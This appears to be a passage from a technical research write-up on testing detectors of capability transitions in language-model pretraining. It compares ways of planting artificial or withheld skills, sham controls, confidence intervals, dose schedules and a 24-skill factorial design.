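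The sham isn't a perfect match for the correct lines. Once the model has learned the table, correct answers produce very little gradient, but the model can never learn to predict the scrambled answers, so they keep adding noise to the weight updates for the rest of the run. The comparison is therefore cleanest in the first few thousand steps. Later in the run, the sham may cause some of any difference in when natural transitions occur.

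The main measurement is the date of each natural transition in each version. Suppose that dates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between the dates in two versions with the same seed. The standard deviation of the difference within a pair is

$$\sigma_d = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If $\sigma$ is 430 steps and $\rho$ is 0.9, this comes to about 190 steps. With ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the average shift would extend about 140 steps either way. Comparing ten planted runs with ten sham runs that had unrelated seeds would give an interval of about 400 steps either way. But if the paired runs diverged so much that $\rho$ fell to 0, pairing would not narrow the interval.

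A test with three seeds would miss most shifts, so a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the run was undisturbed. The team should decide beforehand how large a shift it can tolerate, such as half the standard deviation between seeds, which is 215 steps in this example. It would then call the run undisturbed only if the whole confidence interval lay between −215 and +215 steps. An average delay of 50 steps, with an interval from −90 to 190, would pass. The team should also report how many runs of each version never reached the transition, because leaving them out could hide a change in the success rate.

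Planting can't affect a natural transition that is already over, so the choice of transition matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) places the formation of induction heads at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models where this was first seen, and in Pythia it happened by about 2.1 billion. At two million tokens per step, that is before step 3,000 in every case. A team that begins planting at step 20,000 therefore needs to measure later transitions, such as the slower-emerging abilities that Baherwani and colleagues tracked. To test whether planting disturbs induction heads, it has to start some runs much earlier. Small changes are most likely to make paired runs diverge at that stage, so it will also need more seeds.

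The test would take a lot of compute but is feasible for small models. If the team follows each version for 20,000 steps after planting begins, each seed takes 100,000 steps, including the shared part. Ten seeds would take a million steps, about as many as seven complete Pythia runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk needed 15 days on eight GPUs to train their 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100,000 steps, so the full test at that size would take about 150 days on the same hardware.

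## More naturalistic insertions and what they cost

The lookup table's symbols, template, isolation and error-free answers make it easy to tell apart from ordinary text. A team can replace any of these with something more natural, but will then usually know less precisely when the model acquired the skill, because the model can learn part of it from text the team didn't plant.

### Invented facts in ordinary prose

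The mildest change is to plant invented facts in documents that read like normal text, which removes the novel tokens and most of the template. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining OLMo models, replacing part of a batch with these passages every 100 steps. The models saw each passage once, ten times verbatim, or ten times in paraphrase.

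The exposure steps are known exactly, but the onset of acquisition can reasonably be dated in more than one way, because the probability of the right answer jumped after each exposure, peaked within about 50 steps and then partly fell back. Suppose each exposure raises the log probability by 0.5 nats and the model loses 0.4 of that before the next one. If it starts 0.95 nats below the pass mark, it first passes at the sixth exposure but stays above the mark only from the tenth, 400 steps later.

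Chang and colleagues also found that exact repeats produced bigger jumps but faster forgetting. With paraphrases, the models gained almost as much on reworded sentences as on the original ones, so a team that wants the model to learn a fact rather than a string should paraphrase. The jumps were about the same size whether the model had already trained on 170 billion tokens or 1.5 trillion, so the team can be fairly flexible about when to plant the fact.

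A gain on the test may not come from the planted facts. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated documents about 100 invented events in five styles: news, social media, encyclopedia, corporate and blog. They discarded questions that a strong model could answer without reading the documents. After they fine-tuned models on a mix containing 5% invented documents, accuracy rose on questions about those events, but it rose nearly as much on questions about events held out of training. The models had apparently learned something about the style of the documents, or the events overlapped more than intended. A team should therefore use the gap in accuracy between planted and held-out events to determine when a model learned the skill. If accuracy starts at 30% on both and rises to 45% on the planted events and 41% on the held-out ones, only 4 of the 15 points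 gained are clearly due to the facts.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, built this kind of comparison into pretraining. They randomly assigned book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies, chats and test questions to appear between 0 and 256 times each. Each copy went between two ordinary documents, with the usual end-of-document markers around it. The insertions made up 0.08% of 100 billion tokens, close to the dose of the lookup table. Because the assignment was random, the items with no copies are a negative control within the same run. The team also deleted 7,540 ordinary documents that matched an insertion, so that the copy counts would be right.

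Two of their results matter for dating. In the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to measurably lower the model's loss on that passage, but a test of exact recall detected nothing until there were 16 copies. When they inserted everything in the first quarter of training, the final model had forgotten it, so a test at the end of the run would have suggested that the model never learned the material.

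### Regularities of model-written text

Language models write most planted prose, because teams need thousands of documents about things that don't exist. Model-written text has its own patterns, and a detector could respond to those rather than to the planted content.

Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, compared human-written training examples with examples from six open models. They measured how easy each example was to learn by averaging the probability a classifier gave to the right answer over the course of training. For sentiment and emotion, most of the synthetic data sets were easier than the human one. For parsing, which means labelling the grammatical links between words, the synthetic sets were much harder, probably because the generating models often produced invalid structures.

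So we can't assume that synthetic data is always too easy. A team also can't easily fix the problem with better instructions. Lago and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt, including one that asked for ambiguous examples, and found no consistent effect on learnability. Which model wrote the examples mattered more. When the researchers switched to a different classifier, the difficulty of synthetic examples also changed more systematically than that of human ones, so a planted skill that looks suitably hard for one architecture may not be for another. They often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much data as they kept because near-duplicates were so common.

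Their experiments used fine-tuned classifiers and labelled examples, so the numbers won't carry over to pretraining. In practice, a sham insertion should come from the same model as the real documents, with only the facts scrambled. Using several models to write the documents would also help, since any one model's habits would make up less of the signal.

### Rewriting real documents in place

A team can avoid generated prose by making small edits to real documents. The topic, style and surrounding words stay natural, and only the edited pattern is new.

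Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, altered a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days". They found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words and, in one version, reordered them all to follow the pattern "five beautiful a days". A model passed a test if it preferred the correct order to all four corrupted versions, which would happen by chance 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the reordered corpus passed 37% of the tests for the order they had seen and about 43% of the tests for the normal English order, even though those examples had been removed from the corpus.

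An edit that goes against the rest of the language may therefore be harder to learn than a natural pattern of the same frequency. That would make it a demanding, and perhaps unfair, test for a detector.

The exposure onset is still exact, because the team knows where it made the first edit. But the model's score before that point won't be zero, so the team needs an unedited run to measure it. The number of existing examples also limits the dose, and the construction occurs in 0.02% of the sentences and other utterances in the corpus.

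### Withholding natural data until a chosen step

The most realistic option is to withhold one kind of real data until a chosen step in the run. The data's wording, structure and noise are then all natural, although its sudden arrival is still artificial.

But models learn a good deal about patterns they have never seen. In *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) built 15 filters, each removing a grammatical pattern from a Wikipedia corpus. One removed every sentence whose subject contained a prepositional phrase, as in "a sketch of lights doesn't appear". They trained 160 models on the filtered and unfiltered versions. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, withholding a pattern lowered accuracy on the matching tests by an average of only 4.6 points, to 68.8%, where guessing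 gives 50%. If a team withheld such data until step 20,000, adding it then would produce little new learning to detect.

Misra and Mahowald's models passed 70% of the tests on their construction when the corpus included it, and 47% when the researchers removed every example they could find. Those scores are 64 and 41 points above chance. The models apparently learned much of the pattern from related phrases such as "a few days".

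In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used gradients to estimate how much every training sentence had contributed to a model's preference for the grammatical version of each of the same 15 patterns. For each pattern, they then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed similar sentences at random. For patterns with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 of those examples reduced accuracy less.

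A team could sharpen the onset by also withholding the indirect evidence, about 2.5% of the corpus, to lower the model's score before the release. This might do little damage elsewhere, since removing one pattern's indirect evidence lowered accuracy on the other patterns by a median of 0.3 points. But removing more related text also makes the skill more isolated, which is one of the things the team was trying to avoid.

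Filters miss some of the examples they are meant to remove. Misra and Mahowald's caught 17 of 18 in a hand-checked sample, which would leave roughly 140 in the corpus. Filters can also remove far too much, since the filter for prepositional phrases discarded 18.5% of all sentences. Withholding rarer patterns removes less data. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026), direct examples of one type of question made up 0.22% of the data, and direct examples of a rule about pronouns such as "herself" made up 0.067%.

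A whole language is easier to filter than a construction, because most documents are in one language. French would also share little with English if the two had separate vocabularies, judging by the gradients that Schäfer and colleagues measured. But a language comprises many skills, and after French was released the model would learn spelling, common words, agreement and much else at different times. The team would again have to date natural transitions one by one.

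These studies compared models trained with and without the withheld data. None released the data partway through a run, so how quickly a model catches up after a late release is still an open question.

### Planted skills that depend on natural ones

A team can also plant something new that the model can learn only by using an ability it gets from ordinary text. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) puts invented words, like the "wug" from a 1958 study of children, into controlled training examples that otherwise use ordinary grammar.

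The lookup task could work similarly. Each symbol would have two partners, and each line would include an English noun. The first partner would be correct if the noun is singular, and the second if it is plural. The model would have to combine the table with what it has already learned about singular and plural nouns. Since the symbols occur nowhere else, the exposure onset would still be exact, and no model could pass the test before then. How long the model takes to learn the task after that would depend partly on how well it has learned English plurals.

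The date is less certain if the natural ability alone lets the model solve some of the test problems. In *Train Once, Answer All*, for example, guessing would solve 4.3% of the one-step maths problems, but the unmodified model solved 39.2%. With a pass mark of 30%, that model would count as having acquired the planted skill without any planted data. The pass mark has to be well above the score of an unplanted run at the same training step, and the team can't know that score until it has trained an unplanted model.

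### Adjusting the dose to make a gain gradual

All these insertions, except the facts that a model learns and forgets, still start suddenly and may produce an unnaturally steep gain. Bordt and Pawelczyk describe an algorithm that could prevent this, although they designed it to find out how often a fact must appear in training for a model to learn it.

They took four of the fictional texts written for Chang and colleagues' study and had a language model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. They also wrote four questions per text. The average probability that the model gives to the right answers, $v$, is the knowledge probe. The target for the probe rises in a straight line over the $S$ steps of training:

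$$p(s) = p^*\,\frac{s}{S}$$

where $p^*$ is the final target, which they set at 0.08. Every 1,000 steps, the algorithm does the following:

1. Measure $v$ and compute the current target $p$.
2. If $v$ is below $0.95p$, double the number of paraphrases to insert over the next 1,000 steps. If $v$ is above $1.05p$, halve it. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Keep the number between 1 and 8,192. Doubling caused temporary spikes, so after step 19,000 they also limited each change to 256 texts, and after step 59,000 to 64.
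4. Insert that many paraphrases, continuing through the list from where the last batch ended.

Halving can bring the probe back down because the model forgets. If forgetting were negligible, the algorithm could only slow the probe's rise.

The probe roughly followed the target, but it was very noisy throughout and ended at 0.05 instead of 0.08. The model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The algorithm inserted 0.1 to 0.8 million tokens per 1,000 steps, or about 0.005% to 0.04% of the data, for a total of 26 million tokens.

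To imitate a natural transition, a team could replace the straight line with an S-shaped curve that takes, say, 10,000 steps to go from 10% to 90% of its final height. The team would have to adjust the dose much more often than every 1,000 steps, because the five doublings from 16 texts to 512 would take 5,000 steps at the original pace, half the transition.

Three problems would remain. The target curve gives only an intended date, and because the probe is so noisy, the team would still have to measure the actual one. A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes. If the model learns the answers to 16 questions suddenly but one after another, $v$ rises gradually while a detector that looks at single examples registers 16 sharp transitions. Finally, the dose now depends on what the model has learned, so a detector could appear to track the learning when it is really tracking the dose. The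 sham run therefore needs to copy the planted run's schedule, inserting the same number of scrambled texts at the same steps.

### Reporting the onset as an interval

The more a skill draws on natural data, the more sense it makes to report its onset as an interval rather than a single training step. The interval can start at the last checkpoint where the planted run is statistically indistinguishable from a run without the planted or released data, and end at the first checkpoint where the model has reached 90% of its eventual gain and stays at or above that level afterward.

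Suppose a team withholds the "beautiful five days" construction until step 20,000. A run trained without it stays at 47% on a 2,000-item test. In the main run, accuracy is 48% at step 21,000, 52% at 22,000, 67% at 27,000 and 70% from 30,000 onwards. With 2,000 items, sampling error could plausibly explain a gap of less than about 3 points, so the interval starts at step 21,000, the last of these checkpoints with a gap that small. It ends at step 30,000, the first of them above 67.7%, where 90% of the 23-point gain has been reached. The real uncertainty is larger if the test items resemble one another or the team has only one seed.

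An alarm at step 25,000 falls inside the interval and counts as a hit. An alarm at step 19,500 came before the release, so it can't be a response to the released data. But it isn't necessarily a false alarm, because at some point before step 20,000 the model went from 6% to 47% by learning from related phrases. The team didn't plant that gain and can't date it any better than other natural transitions, so it should leave such alarms unscored.

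With an interval 9,000 steps wide, the team can tell whether a detector picked up the skill but can say very little about whether it gave 1,000 steps of warning. The same rule might give an interval of a few hundred steps for the original lookup table. It therefore makes sense to measure timing mainly on artificial skills and sensitivity mainly on natural-looking ones.

### A design with 24 planted skills

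A team that plants a single, moderately realistic skill won't learn which aspect of realism matters, so it would do better to vary the aspects separately. Wei and colleagues used this kind of factorial design for their main models, crossing two model sizes with two amounts of training data and the presence or absence of insertions.

For the lookup task, there could be two levels each of token novelty, shared structure and noise:

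| Property | More separable version | Less separable version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | New symbols | Common English nouns |
| Structure | 64 items with one partner each | 32 items with two partners each, chosen by whether an English noun in the line is singular or plural |
| Noise | Every answer correct | 20% of answers wrong |

These combine into eight forms of the skill, each with 64 pairs to learn. Planting each form at doses of 0.03%, 0.1% and 0.3% gives 24 planted skills. The team should use the cosine between gradients to check that the version with two partners overlaps more with ordinary text, since a design that only looks more natural would test nothing.

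Five seeds give five attempts to detect each skill, minus any in which the model never passed the held-out test, which the team has to report separately. Even five hits out of five give a lower bound of only 55% on a single cell's detection rate. The comparison between levels is stronger because it has 60 attempts with new symbols and 60 with common nouns.

A second useful figure is the lowest dose at which the detector finds each form in at least four runs out of five. For an imaginary detector, the results might be:

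| Tokens | Structure | Answers | Lowest dose detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Isolated | Correct | 0.03% |
| New | Isolated | Noisy | 0.03% |
| New | Shared | Correct | 0.1% |
| New | Shared | Noisy | 0.3% |
| Familiar | Isolated | Correct | 0.03% |
| Familiar | Isolated | Noisy | 0.1% |
| Familiar | Shared | Correct | 0.1% |
| Familiar | Shared | Noisy | Not detected |

Shared structure is the main obstacle here. In all four comparisons where only the structure changes, sharing it makes the detector need at least three times the dose or fail altogether. Familiar words matter only when the answers are noisy. The objection that planted skills are too separable would be right about this detector, but their novel symbols, which look most artificial, would be a minor reason.

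If the lowest detectable dose were the same for all eight forms, the detector would seem to depend on the size of the signal and not on how artificial it is, and the simple lookup table would be a good control, at least over this range. If detection fell sharply when the symbols became ordinary nouns, the team should suspect that the detector had been responding to the new vocabulary, and the sham runs would show whether it had. If the detector missed everything at 0.03% but the transitions at that dose were also much slower, the slower transitions might be the cause.

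These comparisons rank planted skills only against one another. To connect the ranking to natural learning, the team has to run the same detector, with the same settings, on natural transitions whose dates it already knows. For example, Pythia develops induction heads abruptly and learns the harder kinds of subject-verb agreement slowly. If the detector found the induction heads but missed the harder kinds of agreement and failed on the last row of the table, the planted and natural results would at least be consistent. If it found all 24 planted skills but still missed agreement, even the hardest planted skill would be too easy, or would differ from agreement in some way the design didn't vary.

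Both of these natural transitions are over by about step 2,000, when the learning rate and gradient noise may be quite different from those at step 20,000. The team could plant a few of the 24 skills that early as well. It could also add a withheld construction to the later runs, which would provide a natural skill with an approximate date at the right stage of training.

### When skills need separate runs

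Putting each skill in its own run would be safest. If the 24 runs share their first 20,000 steps and then each continue for another 20,000, they need 500,000 steps per seed. At the speed Bordt and Pawelczyk reported for their 1.5-billion-parameter model, one seed would take 75 days on eight GPUs, and five seeds would take more than a year.

Three runs with eight skills each would need only 80,000 steps per seed, or 12 days. Adding a matching sham for each run raises that to 21 days per seed, or about 105 days for five seeds. Planted data would make up roughly 1% to 1.3% of each run if the team spread the doses evenly.

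Some skills can't share a run, though. Versions of the table that pair the same nouns with different partners would contradict each other. Two doses of the same form shouldn't share a run either, even if they use different words, because a model that has learned the format from the 0.3% version will probably learn the 0.03% version sooner. So each run should contain all eight forms once, with the doses rotated between runs. A skill also has to be kept apart from any skill that forms part of it, and withheld data has to be kept apart from any planted text that contains it.

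The eight forms are still similar enough that they might affect one another. The dependence test from *Train Once, Answer All* would catch strong effects before the main runs. Wei and colleagues checked more directly by training three extra models, each with only one of their three groups of insertions. Each model behaved like the full model on the group it was trained with. For the lookup skills, the team could train a few of the 24 alone and compare their acquisition dates with those from the shared runs. If sharing a run shifted the dates more than changing the seed does, the team would need separate runs.

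Separate runs are also necessary for a detector that reports only that some transition has occurred. If eight skills started at the same step, almost any alarm would be close to the transition for one of them, and coincidental matches would count as hits. Staggering the starts would help, but learning the earlier skills would then help the model learn the later ones, so the team would have to vary the order across seeds.
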